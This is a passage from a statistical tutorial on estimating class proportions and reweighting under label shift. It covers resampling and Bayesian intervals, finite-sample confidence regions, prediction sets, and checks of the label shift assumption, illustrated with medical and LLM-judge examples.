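They also used real votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers. GPT-4.1-mini judged the same pairs, and they estimated its error rates from a random tenth of the human votes. For six models, the 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to separate models of similar strength. The labelled tenth was a random sample of the same data, so this test also involved no shift in class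 proportions.

For each of seven judges on this benchmark, estimating the win rate from the human votes alone would have had a lower variance than using those votes to correct the judge. By the formula in Lee and colleagues, a judge that is equally accurate on correct and incorrect answers must be right more than 85% of the time for correction to have the lower variance. Near that threshold, it does so only for models that are right about half the time.

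That comparison assumes that the human labels come from the test data. If they come from other data with a different share of correct answers, the human labels alone give a biased estimate. Prediction-powered inference, a popular correction that adds the average difference between the human labels and the judge's to the raw score, is also biased in this case. Inversion avoids this bias if label shift holds.

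### Resampling both data sets

Resampling works for any number of classes. The user redraws the labelled cases and the target cases separately, recomputes the weights, and repeats both steps many times. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of each weight give a 95% interval.

The resampled units should be independent. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* used pairs of review items from 82 papers. Because pairs from the same paper tend to be alike, it resampled whole papers in each of 10,000 rounds, and each round also drew new error rates for the GPT-5.4 judge from binomial distributions.

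Redrawing the error rates makes a large difference here because the judge's false positive rate is estimated from only three errors in 94 pairs. If the raw share of similar pairs is exactly 10%, the corrected share is 8.1%, and uncertainty in the error rates alone gives an interval from about 3% to 11.5%. The study already had 65,704 judged pairs, and judging more would not narrow this interval.

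Percentile intervals can be too short in small samples. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found that 95% intervals for a single proportion routinely contain the true rate less than 95% of the time when that rate is 80% or more and there are fewer than 50 cases. A good classifier has a true positive rate in that range, and rare classes have few labelled cases. The paper recommends adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure before resampling. In the earlier example of a classifier that flags all five labelled positives, the resampled true positive rates would then vary around 6/7, or 86%, instead of always being 100%.

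Li and colleagues object that resampling takes hundreds or thousands of refits and gives no finite-sample guarantee. The number of refits matters little for BBSE, since each one only solves a small set of equations. More seriously, they object that it is unclear how to turn the resampled weights into a joint region that contains all the true weights with a chosen probability. With ten classes, separate 95% intervals will often miss at least one true weight.

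Resampling also captures only chance variation, not the error caused by a wrong assumption. In the earlier case where shared error rates favoured the less accurate of two models, Fiedler's 95% interval for the difference in accuracy ran from −49 to −19 percentage points, although the true difference was +4.8. With separate error rates, the interval ran from −64 to +53 points, which includes the true difference but is too wide to be useful. Fiedler recommends that reports state which sources of randomness an interval covers.

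### Bayesian intervals

A Bayesian method starts from a prior distribution over the class proportions and updates it with the observed counts. The resulting interval cannot include negative proportions. For example, if the shared classifier flags 1 of 50 target patients, the two-class formula estimates the share of positives at −4.6%. With a flat prior and known error rates, the Bayesian method gives a 95% probability that this share is below about 10%.

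Ziegler and Czyż's method, which Moreo and colleagues call BayesianACC, is the Bayesian counterpart of BBSE with hard predictions.

*Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* extends the idea to binned scores for two classes. Its method, Precise Quantifier, puts the same number of validation cases in each bin. It then jointly estimates the share of positives and the fraction of each class that falls into each bin, so the interval reflects uncertainty in both the labelled and the target data. Its intervals were narrower than those of existing methods when the classifier was strong and the validation set was large relative to the target set.

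Those intervals are for the share of positives among the sampled target cases. A user who needs weights for future patients should use the share in the population, which the method also estimates, but with less certainty.

Moreo and colleagues give a Bayesian form of their density method that works for any number of classes. It treats the estimated distribution of each class's scores as exact, which can make the intervals too narrow. The method therefore raises the likelihood to the power 1/T, where a T above 1 widens the intervals. The user chooses T on held-out labelled data.

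The evidence is mixed on whether Bayesian intervals are better than resampling. Tasche's simulations suggested that resampling was precise enough, while Ziegler and Czyż's intervals seemed to be narrower without losing coverage. For most users, resampling with imaginary cases is probably the easier choice, but a Bayesian method is worth the extra work when a class may be absent from the target.

### Regions that hold at any sample size

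Si, Park and colleagues (2023), in *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift*, introduced weight intervals that are valid for samples of any size. They start with a Clopper–Pearson interval for every entry of C and r. This exact interval for a proportion has at least its stated coverage at any sample size. There are k² + k entries, so if each interval misses with probability at most δ/(k² + k), all of them contain their true values with probability at least 1 − δ.

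With two classes and 95% confidence, that means six intervals at 99.2% each. For 2,000 labelled and 5,000 target patients in the shared example, they are:

| | True positive | True negative | Predicted share, r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 0.056 to 0.086 | 0.034 to 0.059 | 0.293 to 0.328 |
| Not flagged | 0.021 to 0.042 | 0.833 to 0.875 | 0.672 to 0.707 |

Si and colleagues then solve Cw = r by Gaussian elimination, the usual method for linear equations, but carry a lower and an upper limit through each step. Elimination subtracts a multiple of the first equation from the second so that w₁ disappears:

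```
w₂ = (r₂ − C₂₁ r₁ / C₁₁) / (C₂₂ − C₂₁ C₁₂ / C₁₁)
```

The lower limit for w₂ is the smallest possible numerator divided by the largest possible denominator:

```
numerator:    0.672 − 0.042 × 0.328 / 0.056 = 0.426
denominator:  0.875 − 0.021 × 0.034 / 0.086 = 0.867
w₂ ≥ 0.426 / 0.867 = 0.49
```

This makes the interval wider than necessary. The numerator uses 0.042 for C₂₁ and 0.056 for C₁₁, while the denominator uses 0.021 and 0.086 for the same two entries. No single matrix can have two values for the same entry, so the limit is lower than any solution a single matrix could give.

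Li and colleagues avoid this by not inverting the matrix at all. They ask which non-negative weights are compatible with the intervals. For given weights, the smallest predicted share that row i allows comes from using the lower limit of every entry, and the largest from using every upper limit. The weights are feasible if this range overlaps the interval for rᵢ. In the example, the conditions are

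```
0.086 w₁ + 0.059 w₂ ≥ 0.293        0.056 w₁ + 0.034 w₂ ≤ 0.328
0.042 w₁ + 0.875 w₂ ≥ 0.672        0.021 w₁ + 0.833 w₂ ≤ 0.707
```

Li and colleagues prove that these inequalities describe the feasible weights exactly. Any weights that satisfy them solve Cw = r for some matrix C and some predicted shares r within the intervals, because moving a row's entries gradually from their lower to their upper limits produces every predicted share in between.

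The feasible weights form a four-sided region here. The interval for each class runs from the smallest to the largest value of its weight in the region. Finding each endpoint is a *linear program*, a standard problem of minimising or maximising a linear expression under linear inequalities, so k classes need 2k of them. The smallest w₂ occurs where the lower left and upper right conditions both hold as equalities, which gives w₁ = 5.55 and w₂ = 0.50.

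| Method | Positives' weight (truth 4) | Negatives' weight (truth 0.667) |
|---|---|---|
| Large-sample formula | 3.3 to 4.7 | 0.62 to 0.72 |
| Linear programming | 2.87 to 5.55 | 0.50 to 0.78 |
| Interval elimination | 2.85 to 5.56 | 0.49 to 0.81 |

The large-sample row includes the chance variation in the number of labelled positives, as the other rows do. The linear-programming interval for positives is about twice as long because it allows for errors near their limits in several entries at once. It also omits the constraint that the entries of C sum to one, so the region contains impossible combinations, such as weights of 5.42 and 0.71, which would imply 54% positives and 64% negatives. Li and colleagues note that adding this constraint would shrink the region, but linear inequalities could no longer describe it.

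Elimination can also return nothing, because it requires the lower limits to stay positive at every step. With the same sample sizes, this happens with the earlier classifier that flags 60% of positives and 40% of negatives. Linear programming still gives an interval, from about 0.96 to 10.6. But a weight of 10 would mean that every target patient is sick, so the interval rules out very little.

The choice between the methods matters little for two classes, but with more classes, elimination repeats its inconsistent choices at every step, which widens its intervals. In simulations by Li and colleagues, intervals from elimination were typically 1.2 times as long as those from linear programming for two classes, and about 1,900 times as long for 200 classes or more. With 500 classes, elimination took 0.26 seconds and linear programming took 1.72, but the difference hardly matters when elimination's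 intervals are so wide.

### Prediction sets that allow for uncertain weights

To restore the guarantee, the user calculates the threshold for every weight vector in the region and takes the most cautious one. A prediction set can then omit the true label only if the region excludes the true weights, which has probability at most δ, or if the set built with the true weights would also have omitted the label, which has probability at most α. Coverage is therefore at least 1 − α − δ, which is 89.98% for the values Li and colleagues used in their experiments (α = 0.1 and δ = 1/5,000).

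Si and colleagues aimed for a stricter guarantee, that the sets meet the target for almost every calibration sample and not just on average. They tested it on five datasets, including chest X-rays and a heart-disease survey, with 100 repetitions each. Treating the estimated weights as exact produced sets that violated the guarantee, even though the smallest labelled sample had 26,000 examples. Sets based on interval elimination satisfied it in every experiment. When the shift was small and data were limited, these sets were about as large as those from a cruder conservative method.

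Li and colleagues compared the two kinds of region on news articles (AGNews), digits (MNIST), small images (CIFAR-10) and news stories with pictures (N24News). They combined seven degrees of shift with eight sample sizes and ran each of the 56 settings 1,000 times, using ten classifiers per dataset. Their appendix gives sample sizes from 1,000 to 8,000, but the main text gives 2,500 as the smallest, which does not fit eight sizes in steps of 1,000.

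On N24News, which has 24 classes, sets built from BBSE weights fell below 90% coverage under the two most severe degrees of shift. Sets built from the region of feasible weights stayed above 90% in every setting and were not much larger than sets built with the true weights. The separate intervals also kept coverage above 90% but gave much larger sets, because together they form a box around the region, and the region fills only a small part of that box. The results on the other three datasets were similar.

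However, the best results, which use the region itself, have no guarantee. Finding the most cautious threshold exactly could take up to 5,000 rounds of optimisation per class, so Li and colleagues used the highest threshold among 1,000 weight vectors sampled from the region, and the true maximum may be higher. The threshold for the box is exact and keeps the guarantee, so a user who needs a provable 90% has to accept its larger sets.

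Part of the extra size comes from the strict confidence level. With 24 classes there are 600 intervals, and at δ = 1/5,000 each may miss with probability one in three million. A user who can accept 88% coverage could choose δ = 0.02 and get a smaller region.

A rare class may have no examples in the validation set. Its weight then has no upper limit, so the software caps it at 500, and the interval for that class reflects the cap rather than the data. This did not happen in the experiments.

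Sometimes the region is empty because no non-negative weights satisfy all the inequalities. In the shared example, this happens if the classifier flags only 2% of the 5,000 target patients, even though false alarms alone should make it flag about 5%. The software then sets the affected class's interval to zero, which a user could mistake for a certain estimate. If label shift holds, the region contains the true weights with probability at least 1 − δ, so it is empty with probability at most δ. An empty region is strong evidence that the source error rates do not apply to the target, and the user should investigate the mismatch before using any weights.

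## Checking whether only the class proportions have changed

BBSE, RLLS and maximum likelihood all assume label shift, and researchers disagree about how much this matters. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues write that real-world data usually violate the assumption, so they draw no general conclusion from their own experiments. Lipton and colleagues recommend BBSE as one of the first things to try even when the assumption fails, because label shift may still be a good approximation. Users therefore have to check how well the assumption fits their data.

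### Why a wrong estimate looks normal

In the earlier example where a milder illness lowers the true positive rate to 50%, the classifier flags 23% of target patients, and BBSE estimates that 28% are positive instead of the true 40%.

The output looks normal. The weights are 2.77 and 0.80, the proportions sum to one, and multiplying C by the weights gives exactly the flagged share of 23%. This would happen with almost any flagged share, because k equations in k unknowns have an exact solution whenever C is invertible. The only possible sign of a problem is a negative weight, which here requires a flagged share below 5% or above 70%. Soft predictions don't help, because the soft matrix is also k by k.

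A confidence interval doesn't reveal the problem either. With 2,000 labelled and 5,000 target patients, the 95% interval runs from about 24% to 31%.

### Detecting that something has changed

Lipton and colleagues' test, black-box shift detection, compares the classifier's predictions on validation data with those on target data. If label shift holds and C is invertible, the predicted shares differ between source and target exactly when the class proportions do. The user can therefore apply any standard test of whether two samples come from the same distribution.

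Lipton and colleagues tried this on MNIST, with 20,000 images each for training, validation and testing. They removed a fraction of the fives from the source and compared the network's outputs with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. With no shift, the p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the false-alarm rate was as intended. With half the fives removed, the test detected the shift more often than a leading kernel test on the images, and did nearly as well as a test that used the true labels. Comparing predictions is easier than comparing images because tests of this kind lose power quickly as dimensions increase.

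In the shared example, with 2,000 validation and 5,000 target patients, a test at the 5% level rejects "no change" if the share of patients flagged changes by more than 1.7 percentage points. That corresponds to a change of about 2.5 points in the share of positives.

Lipton and colleagues suggest correcting the classifier only when the test detects a shift, since correction can do harm when nothing has changed. But detecting a shift doesn't show that it is label shift. Suppose a new scanner raises the false positive rate from 5% to 27% while the prevalence of the disease stays at 10%. The classifier flags 31% of patients, the test decisively rejects "no change", and BBSE estimates the prevalence at 40%.

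A negative result is also inconclusive, because two changes can cancel out. If the disease's prevalence rises to 14.4% while the true positive rate falls to 50%, the flagged share stays at 11.5%.

### Testing label shift itself

Testing the assumption requires more kinds of output than classes. The earlier section on using the weights divided the unflagged patients into a doubtful group and a clear one, which gives three outputs for two classes, so the equations may have no exact solution. The table shows two ways the true positive rate could fall to 50%. In one, the newly missed patients look doubtful, and in the other, 31% of sick patients look exactly like healthy ones.

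| Output | Positives, source | Negatives, source | Target share if 27.7% were positive | Actual share, missed cases look doubtful | Actual share, missed cases look healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 70% | 5% | 23.0% | 23.0% | 23.0% |
| Doubtful | 20% | 8.9% | 12.0% | 21.3% | 12.0% |
| Clear | 10% | 86.1% | 65.0% | 55.7% | 65.0% |

If the missed cases look doubtful, the failure is obvious. Among 5,000 target patients, the user expects about 600 doubtful cases and finds about 1,070. No share of positives can explain this, because even if all 5,000 patients were positive, only about 1,000 would be doubtful.

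If the missed cases look healthy, the target X-rays have exactly the distribution they would have under label shift with 27.7% positives, so looking at the full images would not help. No test on unlabelled data can detect this kind of failure, so passing such a test never proves that label shift holds.

Lipton and colleagues describe a more general check that uses a *kernel*, a function that scores how similar two inputs are. If label shift holds, reweighting the source cases by class should make them resemble the target cases in every feature. Write x for source inputs, x′ for target inputs and k(·,·) for the kernel. The check computes

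```
distance² =  average of ŵᵢ ŵⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)   over pairs of source cases
             − 2 × average of ŵᵢ k(xᵢ, x′ⱼ)   over source–target pairs
             + average of k(x′ᵢ, x′ⱼ)   over pairs of target cases
```

where ŵᵢ is the estimated weight of case i's true class. The distance should be about as large as sampling error alone would make it. The user can apply the kernel to features extracted from the inputs, such as the activations in a network's last layer.

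The features must contain more than the predicted class. If the kernel is 1 for two cases with the same prediction and 0 otherwise, BBSE weights estimated from the same data make the distance exactly zero, for the reason given above.

Lipton and colleagues don't give a threshold for the distance, but one way to find it is by simulation. The user splits the labelled validation data, draws artificial target sets with the estimated class proportions from one part, and repeats the whole calculation on each set with the other part as the source. Label shift holds in these sets by construction, so a real distance larger than 95% of the simulated ones is evidence against label shift in the real target data.

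An easier check is to compare the estimates from soft inversion and maximum likelihood, as described earlier. If they disagree even though the classifier is well calibrated on held-out source data, the label shift assumption probably doesn't hold.

### Labelling a few target cases

With labelled target data, we can check the error rates directly and detect changes that unlabelled data can't reveal. In the example with the milder illness, a random sample of 100 target patients contains about 40 positives, of whom the classifier flags about 20 instead of the expected 28. Comparing the positives in a sample of this size with 200 labelled source positives would reveal the change about 70% of the time.

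Hospitals often follow up only the patients whom a test flags. If the user labelled only those patients here, it would hide the problem.

| Group | Share sick, according to BBSE | Actual share sick |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients | 84% | 87% |
| Unflagged patients | 11% | 26% |

Among 50 unflagged patients, the user would expect about five to be sick but would find 13. With the new scanner, by contrast, BBSE implies that 90% of flagged patients are sick, but only 23% are. The labelled sample should therefore include both flagged and unflagged patients.

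### When the inputs change instead

Under covariate shift, BBSE corrects for a change that has not occurred. In the first section's example, it would estimate 40% positives when the true proportion is 21%.

Moreo compared estimators under both kinds of shift. For the covariate-shift tests, Moreo trained three language models to recognise positive reviews, using reviews from one website (IMDb, Rotten Tomatoes or Yelp). Test samples contained 250 reviews each, with a growing fraction from a different site. The next table gives the average error for one case, with RoBERTa trained on IMDb and the new reviews taken from Rotten Tomatoes.

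| Method | Error in the share of positives |
|---|---|
| Recalibrating for covariate shift (TransCal), then averaging | 3.8 points |
| Averaging the probabilities | 7.3 points |
| Counting predictions | 9.7 points |
| Soft inversion, maximum likelihood and the density method | 13 to 16 points |

The ranking of the methods nearly reversed under label shift. Moreo tested this on ten tabular datasets with four types of classifier, varying the true share of positives from 0% to 100%. Of 13 methods, the density method had the best average rank (4.1), followed by soft inversion (4.5). Counting had an average rank of 9.0, and TransCal came last at 9.7. Moreo concludes that users need to be fairly sure which kind of shift they face before choosing a method.

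DoC did reasonably well under both kinds of shift. It learns from simulated samples how a classifier's confidence relates to its accuracy, and Moreo converts its output into class proportions. But the user still has to choose which kind of shift to assume, because in the label-shift tests Moreo trained DoC on samples that simulated label shift.

In the covariate-shift tests, all three review datasets were half positive, so the true share of positive reviews hardly changed. Answering "50%" every time would have given an average error of only about 2.5 points. The tests show that label-shift methods can mistake a new style of writing for a change in proportions, but not how well averaging follows a proportion that really changes.

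### When a class changes its appearance

A class can change because the mix of cases within it changes. Suppose the classifier catches 90% of severe cases and 40% of mild ones. If the severe share of cases falls from 60% in the source to 20% in the target, the true positive rate falls from 70% to 50%, even though severe and mild cases each look the same as before.

Azizzadenesheli and colleagues discuss this problem using the example of symptoms that depend on a patient's city and living conditions as well as on the disease. Label shift may then hold only among patients with the same city and living conditions. If these are recorded, the method still applies, and the user can, for example, estimate the proportions separately for each city. An attribute recorded only in the source data, such as severity, can instead define extra classes, here "severe", "mild" and "healthy". The classifier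 then needs at least three outputs that distinguish these classes.

For departures that the user can't remove, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues extend their bound on the loss of the retrained classifier. Their Theorem 2 adds one term:

```
target loss − best target loss ≤ (bound under label shift) + 2(1 + λ) dₑ

dₑ = average of |1 − p(x | y) / q(x | y)| over target cases
```

The quantity dₑ is zero under label shift, and λ is the fraction of the estimated shift that RLLS applies. In the example with the milder illness, if the flag is the only input, the average is 0.4 among positives and zero among negatives, so dₑ is 0.16. The extra term is then 0.64 with full correction and 0.32 with none, while the loss itself can't exceed 1. A richer input can only increase dₑ. The user can't calculate dₑ without target labels.

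The theorem as printed also seems incomplete, because its extra term doesn't depend on σ_min, even though changed error rates distort the weights more when the classifier is weak, as shown earlier. For example, the earlier weak classifier flags 19% of positives and 9% of negatives. If its false positive rate rises to 11% in a target with 44% positives, BBSE and RLLS estimate 55% positives with unlimited data. If the new classifier can only give everyone the same answer, it will choose "sick" and be wrong 56% of the time instead of 44%. The excess loss is 0.12, which is above the theorem's limit of 0.09.

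Li and colleagues tested prediction sets on real data that probably violate the label shift assumption. The data came from nuImages, a dataset of street photographs for research on self-driving cars. They used objects photographed in Singapore as the source and those in Boston as the target, with 15 classes such as cars, barriers and pedestrians. Some proportions differed greatly. For example, trailers made up 0.15% of the Singapore objects and 3.8% of the Boston ones, a weight of about 26.

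Li and colleagues had labels for both cities, so they could compute the true weights. Even with these, the sets contained the correct class less than 90% of the time. Under label shift, the true weights would have guaranteed 90%, so the shortfall suggests that the objects also looked different in Boston, which better weight estimates could not have fixed.

Sets built from confidence regions for the weights kept their coverage above 90%, but a simulation shows why this is unreliable. Li and colleagues generated five classes of points and increased the variance within each class by 20% in the target. The table gives the resulting coverage.

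| Source and target cases, each | True weights | BBSE weights | Confidence region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 87.2% | 86.6% | 91.3% |
| 500 | 87.3% | 87.1% | 91.1% |
| 5,000 | 87.2% | 87.0% | 89.1% |
| 100,000 | 87.2% | 87.0% | 87.5% |

With little data, the region happens to be wide enough to cover the true class proportions despite the wrong assumption. As the sample grows, the region shrinks and no longer makes up for the error. Good coverage in a small pilot study may therefore not last with more data.

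### New classes and contamination

The target may contain cases that belong to none of the source classes, such as patients with a new disease or images corrupted by a faulty scanner. The user usually wants the class proportions among the remaining cases.

Hard-prediction BBSE limits the error from foreign cases, because each one can change only one prediction. Suppose that 10% of target cases are foreign and 40% of the rest are positive. BBSE estimates 35% positives if the classifier flags none of the foreign cases, and 51% if the classifier flags all of them. The possible error grows in proportion to the number of foreign cases and is larger for a weaker classifier.

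Lecestre (2026), in *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification*, proves a guarantee for maximum likelihood. Let ε be the fraction of foreign cases, β the true proportions among the others and β̂ the estimate. If the user knows the exact class probabilities in the source, then with probability at least 1 − e^(−ξ),

```
constant × (Σᵢ |β̂ᵢ − βᵢ|)² ≤ ε + ( k log(m/k) + ξ ) / m
```

The foreign cases can come from any distribution. The same bound holds for a fixed number of outliers, where ε is their share of the sample. Lecestre notes that the only earlier guarantee of this kind for label shift covered one specific type of contamination. A separate result allows for inexact class probabilities but adds an error term.

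The bound is mainly of theoretical interest. It limits the squared error, so the limit on the error itself grows with √ε, which is much larger than ε when ε is small. With the constants in the proof, the bound for two classes is uninformative if there are fewer than about 100 million target cases or if more than 0.3% of the cases are foreign.

Lecestre sees the result as support for experiments by Saerens and colleagues, which suggested that maximum likelihood is more robust than the confusion-matrix method. But the theorem doesn't cover BBSE or RLLS, so it can't show which method is more robust.

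### What to do when a check fails

A failed check may have a technical cause, such as a different image format or an adjusted threshold. Fixing that cause may make the label shift assumption hold again. If the user can trace the change to a recorded attribute, estimating the proportions within each group defined by that attribute may be enough. A new class requires labelled examples and a classifier that can recognise it. If the inputs cause the class and covariate shift is more plausible, averaging calibrated probabilities is a better choice than inverting the confusion matrix.

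In other cases, the best solution is to label some target patients and estimate the proportions from them, which requires no assumption about the shift. Sampling flagged and unflagged patients separately makes the estimate more precise. In the example with the milder illness, 87% of flagged and 26% of unflagged patients are sick, so the share of positives is 0.23 × 0.87 + 0.77 × 0.26 = 40%. With 20 flagged and 80 unflagged patients, chosen at random within each group, the standard error is about 4.2 points, compared with 4.9 for 100 patients chosen at random overall.

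If target labels are unavailable, the user can report a range for the proportion of positives. If the true positive rate in the target could be anywhere from 50% to 80%, and the false positive rate is still 5%, a flagged share of 23% implies that between 24% and 40% of the target examples are positive.

The weights may still be useful when a check fails. With the milder illness, the BBSE estimate of 28% is closer to the true 40% than the source proportion of 10%. With the new scanner, the true proportion is still 10%, so the BBSE estimate of 40% is much worse than no correction. Both changes can make the checks on unlabelled data fail, so the user needs target labels, or knowledge of what changed, to decide whether to apply the weights.
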